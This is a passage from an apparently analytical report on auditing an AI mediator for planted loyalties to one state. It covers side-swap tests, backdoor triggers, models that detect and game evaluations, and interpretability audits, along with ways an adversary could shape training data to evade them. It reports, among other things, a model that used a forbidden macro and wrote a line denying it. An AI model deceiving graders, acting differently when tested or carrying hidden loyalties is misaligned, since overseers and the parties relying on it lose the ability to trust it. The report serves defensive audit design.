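Those figures overstate the bias, because two long answers always differ somewhat, and random differences don't cancel out in this score as they do in a side-swap average. The excess over the control pairs is more informative. It ranged from 0.50 for Gemma-4-31B to 2.11 for Qwen3.5-122B, and was unlikely to be due to chance for any of the seven models. The researchers also reworded the opening sentence without changing the countries. Exchanging the countries raised the inconsistency 1.24 points above the level this rewording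 caused in the contested pairs, and 0.57 points above it in the controls.

The unevenness was greatest for China and Taiwan (5.33 on average) and Russia and Ukraine (5.24), and smallest for Ethiopia and Eritrea (2.89). The two Qwen models scored 1.63 and 2.43 points higher on pairs involving China than on other contested pairs. GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest score partly because it often refused both versions, which is even-handed but would make it a poor mediator.

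Asking for reasons can change the result. In the endorsement experiment from *Geopolitical alignment*, models scored two policies out of 100, first with a number alone and then with a short justification. The columns show the endorser:

| Model and type of answer | US | EU | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, number only | 80.5 | 78.6 | 66.6 | 63.2 |
| GPT-5, with reasons | 82.2 | 82.5 | 70.2 | 65.7 |
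| Claude Sonnet, number only | 72.0 | 72.0 | 54.5 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet, with reasons | 72.0 | 72.0 | 53.9 | 49.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, number only | 85.0 | 83.0 | 49.9 | 36.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasons | 85.0 | 81.2 | 69.2 | 52.2 |
| DeepSeek, number only | 85.2 | 83.5 | 84.8 | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek, with reasons | 74.8 | 74.5 | 61.5 | 47.8 |

DeepSeek looked impartial when it gave only numbers, but not when it also had to explain them. The experiment was small, with ten runs for each combination of policy and endorser. But the specification requires the mediator to give reasons for its starting points, so the states should ask for reasons when they test it.

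The language of a question matters as much as the model's country of origin. *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (2025) separated the two effects. On factual questions, the answers varied mainly with the language. On East Asian disputes, such as the one over the islands that Korea calls Dokdo and Japan calls Takeshima, the model's origin mattered more, especially when its own country was involved.

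Official American tests of Chinese models also found a difference between languages. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, checks how often a model's answers agree with Chinese Communist Party talking points. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that the model agreed with about 26 per cent of these talking points in Chinese and 7 per cent in English. In an earlier evaluation, 12 per cent of DeepSeek V3.1's responses agreed with the talking points in Chinese and 5 per cent in English, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The two models' figures are not comparable because CAISI used a larger set of questions for Kimi. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's models gave four times as many "inaccurate and misleading"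 answers to politically sensitive questions as American models did.

A model can also show partiality through the questions it refuses to answer. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* describes a 2026 study in PNAS Nexus that tested nine models on 145 sensitive political questions. The Chinese models refused 30 to 60 per cent of the questions, while the Western models refused at most 3 per cent.

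CAISI is not a neutral examiner. In NIST's announcement of CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation, the US commerce secretary said the evaluation proved that "American AI dominates". The measurements may still be sound, but B would be unlikely to accept A's commerce ministry as the only judge of the mediator.

Developers who test their own models have a similar conflict of interest. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tested models on 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political positions. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent for even-handedness, followed by Grok 4 (96), Claude Opus 4.1 (95), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (94), GPT-5 (89) and Llama 4 (66). Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers, including its own. In a check, it agreed with GPT-5's grades on 92 per cent of the pairs, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed on only 85 per cent.

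Graders can agree overall and still differ in what they count as fair. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* notes that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Anthropic also says the test covers mainly American politics and single replies, so A and B can learn little from a high score about a mediation that lasts for weeks.

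OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* estimates that under 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT responses show any political bias. Most of those responses presumably have nothing to do with politics, so the figure is weak evidence about the ones that do. The more relevant finding is that OpenAI's models stayed nearly objective on neutral prompts but showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. Submissions about a recent war will be emotionally charged, so the test cases should be too.

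*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that a deployed model consulted one individual's views. This looks more like loyalty to a person than a general political lean. A and B could find such searches in the mediator's logs, but a model that had absorbed the same opinions in training would leave no such record.

### Steady bias and hidden triggers

*AI Integrity* calls systematic ideological bias the least worrying kind of subversion because standard evaluations reveal it fairly easily. The evidence mostly supports this. Abboud and colleagues found uneven treatment in every model they tested, and A and B could measure a steady gap to within half a point in about two hours of computing. But DeepSeek would have passed a test that used only numerical answers, and testing only in English would have missed most of Kimi's agreement with the party line. Testers can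 easily detect steady bias if they use the languages, subjects and types of answer that the real sessions will use.

Conditional loyalty is much harder to find when auditors don't know what triggers it. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that black-box audits detected little even when the auditors knew the beneficiary, while screening the training data did better.

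A and B are in much the same position as those informed auditors. B suspects that the mediator might favour A, but doesn't know what would trigger this. Suppose the trigger is a three-word phrase from a vocabulary of 20,000 words. There are 8 × 10¹² such phrases, and a 10,000-word submission can contain about 10,000 of them. At the machine's rate of 10,000 sessions in six hours, B would need about 55 years to try them all, or a little over six months with 100 machines. A fourth word would multiply the time by 20,000. The backdoor might also stay inactive when the phrase appears among random words, or be triggered by a situation that no list of phrases would cover.

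B does have one advantage, because a trigger helps A only if it appears in a real session. The states could therefore run a side-swap test on the real submissions before anyone sees the proposal. They would have to do this in the sealed room where their computers re-run the mediator's answers, because the test needs both sides' confidential information. If a phrase in A's submission makes the mediator favour A, the upstream score will change when the test puts B in A's role and keeps the phrase.

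The swap would miss a backdoor that rewards whoever uses its trigger phrase, just as it would miss the old-fashioned courtesy in the training data. Running another version of the test in the room, with both submissions reworded by software, could catch some of these backdoors. If the proposal changes a great deal when the submissions' meaning hasn't, the wording had too much influence.

One pair is very little evidence when differences have a standard deviation of 10 points. If that spread comes from the random choice of words, averaging 100 repetitions would reduce it to 1 point. The room should release only a pass or a fail, because the exact gap might reveal something about a private limit. Real cases are also the hardest to swap, so a fail should lead to an investigation rather than an accusation.

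### When the mediator recognises a test

All of this evidence is weaker if the mediator can tell that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models which of 746 records of conversations and coding sessions came from tests and which came from real use. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

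The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 at the top. In each of the three families of closed models, the newest did best. The four open models, which are closer to what A and B would use, scored between 0.78 and 0.81. Li and colleagues regard these scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, though this assumes the model answers honestly.

The evidence is mixed on whether models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports experiments by Neo Research in which Kimi K2.6 recognised a test and adjusted its responses 60 per cent of the time, GLM 5.1 39 per cent and DeepSeek V4 Pro 17 per cent. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behaved much the same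 whether or not they said they were being tested.

A mediator may recognise a test and say nothing, so reading its stated reasoning won't settle whether it recognised the test. For this reason, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) measures separately how often a model mentions a test unprompted and how well it can identify one when asked. Mentions can still be enough to undermine a result. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of one frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often.

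For A and B, the mediator's natural habits matter less than what a saboteur could train into it. *A Calibrated Instrument* also describes work by Hua and colleagues, who in 2025 trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. A's engineers could similarly train the mediator to favour A only when it doesn't recognise a test. Suppose this produces a 2-point gap, but the mediator recognises nine tests in ten and is fair in those. The average gap in testing falls to 0.2 points, and the number of pairs needed to detect it rises from 196 to 19,600.

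The states can make their tests harder for the mediator to recognise by using files that diplomats wrote in real past disputes, with the same prompt, tools and session length as in the talks. They could first ask a copy of the mediator whether each case looks like a test, and discard the cases it most confidently identifies as tests. Li and colleagues found that the best questions for this differ from model to model, so the states would have to find the ones that work best on their mediator. A mediator trained to deceive might also lie when asked this.

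The live side-swap test is harder to evade because one of its two versions is the real case. The mediator may detect that the other version is false, since B never signed the treaty, and act fairly in that version. But if it favours A in the real version, half of the usual gap remains, and it could remove that half only by being fair in the real case too.

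## Looking inside the model for a hidden loyalty

A side-swap test reveals a loyalty only if the loyalty affects the proposals made during the test. State B can also use its white-box access to look for a loyalty that has not yet shown up in the proposals. Even a fair mediator will represent A's ministers, dams and grievances in more detail than B's, because its base model was trained on far more text about A, so this difference alone does not show loyalty to A. B has to find out whether A's interests affect the mediator's choice of terms in a way that the interests of B, or of a comparable third state, do not.

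The evidence is in the model's activations. For every token the model reads or writes, each layer produces a list of numbers, *h*, which it passes to the next layer. A model of the mediator's size typically has about 60 layers, each producing about 5,000 numbers per token, so a session of 50,000 tokens generates about 15 billion numbers. B needs a way to reduce these to something a person can judge.

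### The 2025 auditing game

In 2025, Marks and colleagues tested whether investigators could find a hidden aim in a model built to have one. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model acquired this aim. The model was first trained on invented documents about an Oxford study. The study listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the automatic graders used in training, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and conceal why.

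Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that four teams investigated the model without knowing its aim, and that three found it. Lamerton and Roger report that asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions, but that methods using sparse autoencoders could recover the aim.

A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation as the sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

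h ≈ Σ fᵢ dᵢ.

Each dᵢ is a fixed direction, called a feature, and nearly all the strengths fᵢ are zero. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. A short list of labelled concepts can therefore describe an activation. B could read this list as the mediator writes A's share of the water. If a feature for A's interests is strongly active there, and no feature for B's interests is similarly active when the mediator writes B's share, B has something to investigate.

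The teams' access to the training data mattered as much as their tools. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that the earlier work's success relied crucially on it. Later in 2025, Bricken and colleagues replaced the human teams with AI agents. The agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, and failed with one whose training data left out the invented documents. The autoencoder may therefore have worked partly as a way to search the training data for incriminating text.

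A and B both hold all the fine-tuning data, so they would start with the access that helped most. But A's doctored conversations would contain no open description of the model's behaviour, unlike the Oxford documents, which a search for "reward model" could find.

### Probes and steering

B knows which loyalty it fears, so it can also build a linear probe to look for it. The probe turns an activation into a single score. B's engineers could give a copy of the mediator the same invented cases twice, first with an instruction to favour A and then with an instruction to be fair. They would average the activations from each set and subtract the second average from the first to get a direction, *w*. The score for a new activation *h* is *w* · *h*. A high score in an ordinary session would suggest that the mediator is in much the same state as when it was told to favour A. A second probe, for favouring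 B, would provide a comparison.

In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that simple linear probes could detect "sleeper agents", models that Hubinger and colleagues had trained to have backdoors that survived safety training. In 2026, Lamerton and Roger still considered it an open question whether probes would work on models trained adversarially to deceive. Much of the research since then has been on tools that can find traits nobody thought to look for.

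Probes and features can show that the mediator has certain information, but not that it uses it. Steering tests this by changing the activation. An engineer chooses a direction *v* and a strength α, replaces *h* with h + αv, and sees how the output changes. It is also possible to remove a direction. Let *u* be a direction of length 1 that separates drafts that help A from drafts that harm A. Replacing *h* with

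h − (h · u)u

deletes that information and leaves the rest.

Any good mediator needs to know which terms help A, so B should repeat the experiment with the direction for B's own interests. If removing the first direction lowers A's score by 5 points and removing the second lowers B's by 1, this would suggest that the mediator had been giving more weight to A's interests. This comparison addresses B's concern much more directly than any list of features.

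Steering can also produce false confessions. When Sheshadri and colleagues steered models towards honesty, the models often admitted to faults they did not have. With steering, an AI agent investigating the models identified the planted behaviour in 22.3 per cent of runs, compared with 35.5 per cent when it could only chat with them. A and B should not accept a confession obtained by steering as evidence.

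### Comparing the mediator with its base model

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compare a fine-tuned model with the version it started from. Their method needs neither the training data nor a suspicion to test:

1. Run both models on the opening words of 10,000 ordinary web texts that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning.
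2. At the middle layer, subtract the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, and average the result for each of the first five tokens. Call this average δ.
3. Insert δ into a prompt that makes the model name the words it most resembles.
4. Add δ to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers everyday questions, and see which subjects intrude.

The researchers tried this on 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, each fine-tuned for one narrow purpose, such as giving risky financial advice or treating false claims about baking as true. An agent based on GPT-5 studied the results and could then send up to five prompts to the models. It identified the general purpose of 91 per cent of the models. The best agent without access to the activations identified 39 per cent, even with 50 prompts. One model had acquired a preference for cats through subliminal learning, and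 the agent discovered this without sending it any prompts.

These models were easy to detect because their training was narrow. Nearly every example pushed the model towards the same subject, so traces of that subject appeared even when the model processed unrelated text. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of ordinary web text, the agents' average grade never exceeded the grade for naming the general subject. Broad training of the kind that produces chatbots left little or no trace.

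If A doctored only one in a hundred of the mediator's training conversations, comparing the mediator with its base model would mostly show the effects of ordinary mediation training rather than those of A's changes.

B might learn more from a different comparison. Since the training run takes only about two hours, the states could train one version of the mediator without A's conversations and another without B's, and compare the mediator with each. The differences would reflect what each state's data had added. This is a proposal, and B would still have to judge whether A's data had added a loyalty or just A's way of writing.

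*AI Integrity* recommends running black-box and white-box tests at every checkpoint, not only on the finished model. A and B could easily do this because their replays recreate every step. If a suspicious trait appeared between steps 3,000 and 3,100, they could start by rereading the 800 conversations used in that interval.

### Models that describe activations

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions, in words, about another model's activations. B could give it an activation from a session and ask, for example, "Whose interests is the mediator considering?" In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained an oracle on about a million examples, including questions with known answers and exercises in predicting the text around an activation. They tested it on 20 models that gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle named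 the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier white-box method.

The oracle was often wrong, and it was not trained to express doubt. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle can also reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that text rather than from the model's own processing. If the text is about a river dispute, "A's interests" is a reasonable guess whether or not the mediator is loyal to A.

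A natural language autoencoder avoids asking a leading question. It consists of two models that start as copies of the one under study. The first receives an activation *h* and writes a description of it. The second tries to recreate the activation from the description alone, producing ĥ. Training rewards the pair for making the error ‖h − ĥ‖² small. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* explains that nobody can check a description directly, because nobody knows what the activation encodes. The quality of the reconstruction substitutes for that check.

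Anthropic has used this tool in audits before releasing its models. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to questions written in English. The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred, well before it replied, that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which somebody had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. In the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, a model forbidden to use macros used one and added a line to its code claiming that it hadn't. The descriptions indicated that the model was thinking about how to mislead a grader, although it had written nothing about doing so.

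The tool can also help detect when a model recognises that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs of this recognition in more than 5 per cent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being tested. A and B could apply the tool to their side-swap tests and give less weight to the cases that the mediator seems to recognise as tests.

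Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also returned to the model from the 2025 game. AI agents with the new tool could find the hidden aim without access to the training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. The choice of layer mattered. When the tool was trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint, its output mentioned reward models. Output from a tool trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through often mentioned particular biases but not reward models.

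The descriptions contain many false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust general themes more than details, and give more weight to claims that recur over several tokens. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) applied a stricter test to an autoencoder for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The test reversed each prominent, specific claim in a description and checked whether the reconstruction changed. Only about 2 per cent of the claims passed. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) extended the method and reduced the number of false claims, but found that long training could make the tool worse at some auditing tasks.

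A describing model's output may also come from its own training rather than from the activations it is given. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that this can happen often, and that a describer could pass one common test without any access to the other model's activations. A describer trained on A's histories of the war might produce a story about A's interests from almost any activation. The states should therefore also run the describer on the base model and on fair and deliberately biased copies of the mediator. If the story stays the same across all of them, they should disregard it.

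### How the methods compare

*AuditBench* is the broadest comparison, and one of its planted behaviours closely resembles the one B fears. Sheshadri and colleagues gave versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model one of 14 behaviours, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on documents that described it or on conversations that demonstrated it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method, which gave 56 models in total. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and an investigation counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

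The best tools were black-box. One set had a second model write up to 100 varied prompts for the model being tested, then showed the agent all the replies. The agent succeeded in 58.0 per cent of runs when the tested model had to continue plain text, and in 53.2 per cent when it had to write the user's next message. White-box tools helped with some models, raising the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on those trained on documents and then trained in the milder way not to confess. On models trained in the stronger way not to confess, the agent did slightly worse with white-box tools than by chatting alone.

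The agents often failed to follow up on useful evidence. One model cheated on programming tests, and the sparse autoencoder listed a feature for the format of programming problems, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles. Better investigators would probably get more from the same tools. B's engineers would also know roughly what they were looking for.

Success rates depended heavily on how the behaviour had been trained into the model. The average across tools was 51.3 per cent for the easiest group, trained on documents with the milder method, and 22.2 per cent for the hardest, trained on demonstrations with the stronger one. In the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The results for the harder groups are the better guide for B, because the specification calls for sample conversations and some of those A contributes could show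 a mediator calmly denying any loyalty. Even these models may be easier to audit than a real mediator with a hidden loyalty, because half the conversations used to plant their behaviour demonstrated it.

### What a clean search is worth

Suppose B initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that A has planted a loyalty. Its search would find 22 per cent of planted loyalties, roughly the rate for the hardest group in *AuditBench*, and would raise a false alarm for 5 per cent of fair mediators. If the search finds nothing, the chance that a loyalty is present becomes

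(0.20 × 0.78) ÷ (0.20 × 0.78 + 0.80 × 0.95) ≈ 17 per cent.

So B would have learned very little. An alarm would raise B's estimate of the chance of a hidden loyalty to only about 52 per cent. With a search that found 80 per cent of planted loyalties, a clean result would reduce that estimate to 5 per cent.

The states can measure their own rates instead of using these. They could run the kind of blind test that Brotz suggested for treaty equipment, with loyalties to A, to B or to a third country planted in some copies of the mediator. But the rates would apply only to the kinds of loyalty that somebody thought to plant.

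A narrow backdoor may be hard to find because the part of the model that responds to the trigger may stay inactive until the trigger appears. Auditors may also search the wrong layer, as happened with the model from the 2025 game. For some kinds of model, the undetectable-backdoor theorem rules out a test that always works.

A can also prepare for the search, because the tools are public and the training run is short. A could privately train models on many doctored datasets, run the tools on each model, and contribute a dataset whose model was not flagged. B should therefore leave some choices open until the data are frozen, and a joint random draw could then settle which layers, test cases and control states to use. A could still prepare for all the likely choices, but this would be harder.

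### When the parties dispute a finding

The researchers in these experiments had little to gain from a false accusation. B might gain a great deal if the talks were going badly, since an alarming chart of the mediator's activations would give it an excuse to leave. A could equally dismiss a genuine finding as a trick. The two states therefore need rules before either begins its search. The following are proposals:

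1. The accuser hands over everything needed to repeat the finding, including the inputs, layers, token positions, random seeds, and the tool with its training data. The accused repeats the work on its own copy of the mediator. If it gets a different result, a neutral laboratory runs the same files.
2. The accused also trains its own version of the tool from the same recipe. Karvonen and colleagues needed 90 processor-hours to train an oracle for a 70-billion-parameter model, or about 11 hours on a machine with eight such processors.
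3. The accuser repeats the test with other states in A's place. A finding counts only if A stands out from these controls by a margin fixed in advance.
4. Each state may search as widely as it likes, but must then register one precise claim and test it on fresh cases, which the two states draw together.

The second rule is needed because a tool can be biased too. If B trained an oracle mostly on examples of mediators that favoured A, the oracle would tend to describe this mediator as favouring A. If the mediator was trained to deny its loyalty, a describer that starts as a copy of it might also deny the loyalty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the reconstruction objective may produce honest descriptions even of a dishonest model, but the states could check this by training a second describer from the base model.

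Lamerton and Roger's experiments show why controls are necessary. They trained a model to be loyal to one politician, then questioned it about that politician and four others. The model appeared loyal in 18 per cent of trials for the chosen politician and in 4 to 8 per cent for the others. In another audit, the smallest model appeared loyal in 70 per cent of conversations before loyalty training and 40 per cent afterwards. Without an untrained model for comparison, an auditor would have accused the wrong model.

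The controls should include A's allies, its rivals and uninvolved countries. If they were all allies, a loyalty to the whole alliance would go unnoticed. Loyalty can spread in this way. When Lamerton and Roger left out the examples that taught a model to ignore other politicians, its loyalty spread to some who were politically similar. Several controls should also be about as prominent as A in the training data, so that familiarity alone does not make A stand out. If A were no different from 99 such controls, it would come first by chance once in 100 tests.

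Registering a claim guards against false findings that arise by chance, which are even more likely here than in the side-swap tests. A team that tried 100 directions in each of 60 layers, with a 1 per cent risk of a false alarm each time, would find about 60 apparent signs of loyalty in a perfectly fair mediator.

The states must also decide what to do if a finding is confirmed. If removing the suspect direction changes the balance of a proposal by more than the 1-point gap they agreed to tolerate, they should stop using the mediator and retrain it. If the effect is smaller, they could keep using it while they investigate, within the time limit they set for other checks. Neither outcome would prove who was responsible, so A would find it easier to accept an honest result if the states had agreed to retrain without assigning blame.

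These tools could also expose the parties' secrets. Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracle on models that followed coded instructions and concealed them, and it recovered the instructions 59 per cent of the time. An oracle used on a live session might reveal B's minimum water share as easily as a loyalty to A. The states should use invented cases for most of this work. If they need to examine activations from real caucuses, they should do so in the sealed room and release only whether the model passed the agreed test.

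## Using an outside auditor

An outside auditor is worth hiring when one party will not show the other its data, when the two disagree about a finding, or when one of them lacks the skill to check. Otherwise, States A and B can each run most of the checks described so far themselves, including replaying the training run, comparing hashes, running side-swap tests and searching the mediator's activations, and an auditor's confirmation would add little.

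Suppose A wants to add records of 500 secret negotiations to the training data. B's readers cannot see them, but B might accept the word of an auditor who can. AI developers already use outsiders this way. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, read an unredacted safety document and could then comment publicly on whether the redactions in the published version were reasonable.

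When the states disagree about a finding, each has a motive to interpret the evidence in its own favor. Under the rules for disputed findings, the files go to a neutral laboratory, but somebody has to choose the laboratory, pay it and decide what it may examine.

If B lacks engineers, it may do better to hire its own experts than to use a neutral auditor, because it needs people who want to find anything A has hidden. These experts would have a reason to exaggerate, since B is paying them to look for problems, but A could repeat their work under the rules that apply to any other accusation.

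### Who inspected whom in arms control

Parties to arms-control agreements have usually checked compliance themselves, which might seem to count against using an outside auditor. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) compares 99 arrangements for checking compliance, drawn from a database of agreements made between 1959 and 2015 that is kept by Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. In bilateral agreements, the parties ran 58 of 61 arrangements. In multilateral agreements, they ran 53 per cent, a body created by the treaty ran 26 per cent, and an existing outside body ran 21 per cent.

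*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) explains the difference mainly by the number of parties. If each of n states inspects every other, they need n(n − 1) sets of inspections, which is 2 for two states and 9,900 for a hundred. A shared inspectorate avoids this. Its findings are also harder for a government to dismiss as politically motivated, which would be just as useful to two states as to a hundred.

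The bilateral treaties in the data include SALT I, INF and START, all between two superpowers with plenty of experts. American inspectors lived beside the missile plant at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah. Each side could also check the other from a distance. The database has ten clauses that forbid interference with a state's own monitoring, such as its satellites, and seven that ban concealment, and all of them are in bilateral treaties. A private copy of the mediator similarly lets A and B do most of the checking themselves. But B may have far fewer experts than A, and it can't learn what A's secret records contain by monitoring from a distance.

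Institutions ran only 21 per cent of all arrangements, but they ran 9 of the 13 for "challenge" inspections, in which one state could accuse another and demand a check. They also tended to have access to wider areas, while states inspecting each other concentrated on particular items. Thirteen cases is a small sample, and most of the institutions belonged to multilateral treaties, so the number of parties may also explain this pattern. The database also doesn't show how well the inspectors did their job. Even so, it suggests that A and B could sensibly do the routine checks themselves and use an outsider for accusations and secret files.

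The two sides could also send their own inspectors instead of using an outsider. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (August 2026) proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's AI companies to enforce a slowdown. They would work beside the staff and have read-only access to messages, work logs, code and records of computer use. The article argues that this would expose few secrets that spies could not steal anyway. A and B could easily put inspectors in the laboratory that trains the mediator. But if A doctored conversations, it would do so in its own ministries, and A is unlikely to let B's officials read the messages there.

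### Five kinds of auditor

The two states could choose a neutral state, an international body, a private firm, a panel with members named by each side, or an AI system working in a sealed room. The table lists proposed terms for each.

| Auditor | Appointment | Payment | Access | Report | How a state might capture it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral state | Both governments invite it | Its own treasury | All training files, but no private talks | Full report to both governments | Trade, aid or arms sales |
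| International body | It picks the inspectors; each state may reject some | Contributions from all its members | All training files and visits to the laboratory | Full report to both governments | A powerful ally, or a threat to its budget |
| Private firm | A draw from a list that both accept | A fixed fee, paid in advance to a neutral bank | Whatever the contract lists | Full report to both governments at the same moment | The hope of later contracts or jobs |
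| Named panel | Two members from each state, who choose a chair | Each state pays its members; both pay the chair | The same files for every member | Majority finding and any dissents | Orders to its members, or pressure on the chair |
| AI auditor | Both states sign the exact models, instructions and questions | Both share the computing costs | Secret files, inside the sealed room | Only the agreed answer | Its training, or instructions hidden in the files |

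A neutral state has its own laboratories and can protect secrets by law, but its intelligence service would want to see both sides' files. The country that hosts the mediator's server should not be the auditor, because it would be auditing its own custody of the server.

An international body is harder for one government to bully, but no suitable one exists. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue for a new inspectorate rather than extra duties for the IAEA. Recruiting its staff would be difficult, because inspectors at the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also loses experienced people because it limits their service to seven years. Powerful states would still have influence over an international body. Andersson Sundén and colleagues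 write that governments have tended not to demand challenge inspections when a great power backed the suspected state.

Private firms have more of the relevant skill, but there are few of them. Brundage and colleagues estimated that probably a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on outside safety evaluations of leading AI models. They estimated that METR had 21 to 50 staff and that Apollo Research, which looks for deception in models, had 15 to 20. With so few specialists, A and B may struggle to find one who has never worked for the base model's developer.

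The best-known weakness of private auditing is that a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can replace it after a bad report. Brundage and colleagues blame this arrangement for "rubber stamping" in financial audits before the 2008 crisis. Making the fee independent of the result helps, but the auditor may still hope for future work. In other fields, regulators often become concerned when one client provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of an audit firm's income. Firms may also have to disclose their financial ties and observe a waiting period before staff move between auditor and client.

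Someone other than the audited company could pay, such as an insurer, a regulator or an industry-wide fund. There is little evidence yet on which arrangement works best. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) called for a task force on how to conduct and fund outside audits, and the 2026 paper still recommends research instead of a particular scheme. A and B have one advantage over a company because they want opposite things from the auditor. If either bought a favourable report, the auditor would be harming the other, who is also a paying client. The advantage shrinks if A is much richer and likely to offer the firm more work later. Choosing the firm by lot and barring it from working for either state for some years would help.

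A panel is the arrangement diplomats know best, and it gives each state at least two members it trusts. But if those members vote as their governments wish, the chair decides every disputed question, and A would need to influence only one person. The states could reduce this risk by drawing the chair by lot from a list agreed before the dispute over the mediator began, and by making the panel publish its reasons. A panel suits contested findings well because its members can rerun an experiment together and see where their results diverge.

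### What the auditor needs to see

An auditor who can only question the mediator would struggle to find a backdoor. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) describes what each kind of access allows. With white-box access to the model's internals, an auditor can calculate which inputs are most likely to make it fail, instead of guessing. The auditor can also search for changes to the model's activations that cause the bad behaviour, which may be easier than finding the words that trigger it. Further training on a few examples can reveal abilities that the developer suppressed but did not remove.

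Casper and colleagues use the example of a model that flatters its users' politics. With black-box access, an auditor can only collect answers and look for flattery. With white-box access, the auditor can also test whether the model's activations reveal the user's politics. If no classifier can tell conservative users from liberal ones using the activations, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to them. An auditor could likewise remove the states' names from submissions and test whether the mediator still recognises A. In a well-documented border dispute it probably would, and the auditor would then have to find out whether recognising A affected the proposals.

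To trace a fault to its source, an auditor also needs what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access, which covers the training data, the code, the documents and the results of the developer's own tests. A and B already share most of this, so they can give it to an auditor with little extra risk. The auditor should also see the discarded training runs, the records of the joint draws, and every conversation that either state vetoed.

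*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, published later in 2024, argues for starting with black-box access because it is the least an auditor needs, works for any kind of model, exposes fewer secrets, and shows how the system actually behaves. These are good reasons to include black-box tests in every audit, but such tests do not help much against a backdoor.

The auditor should keep some test cases secret from both states, so that A cannot adjust its data until a private copy of the mediator passes them. Brundage and colleagues want a similar rule for companies, which would promise not to keep or train on an auditor's questions. Here the auditor could run its cases on its own copy of the weights, so A and B would not have to rely on a promise.

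Casper and colleagues describe several ways to audit secret records like A's without the auditor taking anything away. The auditor could develop tests on a mock model and invented data, then send them to A to run on the real files. A could tamper with that step, so B should insist that the auditor work in the sealed room, on a machine both states have checked. Non-disclosure agreements work for company auditors, who can lose their licence or end up in court, but they would be a weak safeguard against an auditor who defected to B with A's diplomatic secrets.

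If A refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should report the refusal and assume the worst about what it could not see. Brundage and colleagues recommend this for companies, following practice in financial auditing. They would also let the company correct factual errors in a draft report and record its objections, but not negotiate the conclusions. Both states should have the same right to correct errors and object, and each should see what changes the other has requested.

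### How much assurance an audit can give

Two audits can reach the same conclusion with very different amounts of evidence behind it. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how far to trust an audit. They wrote them for whole companies, and their cost estimates are rough:

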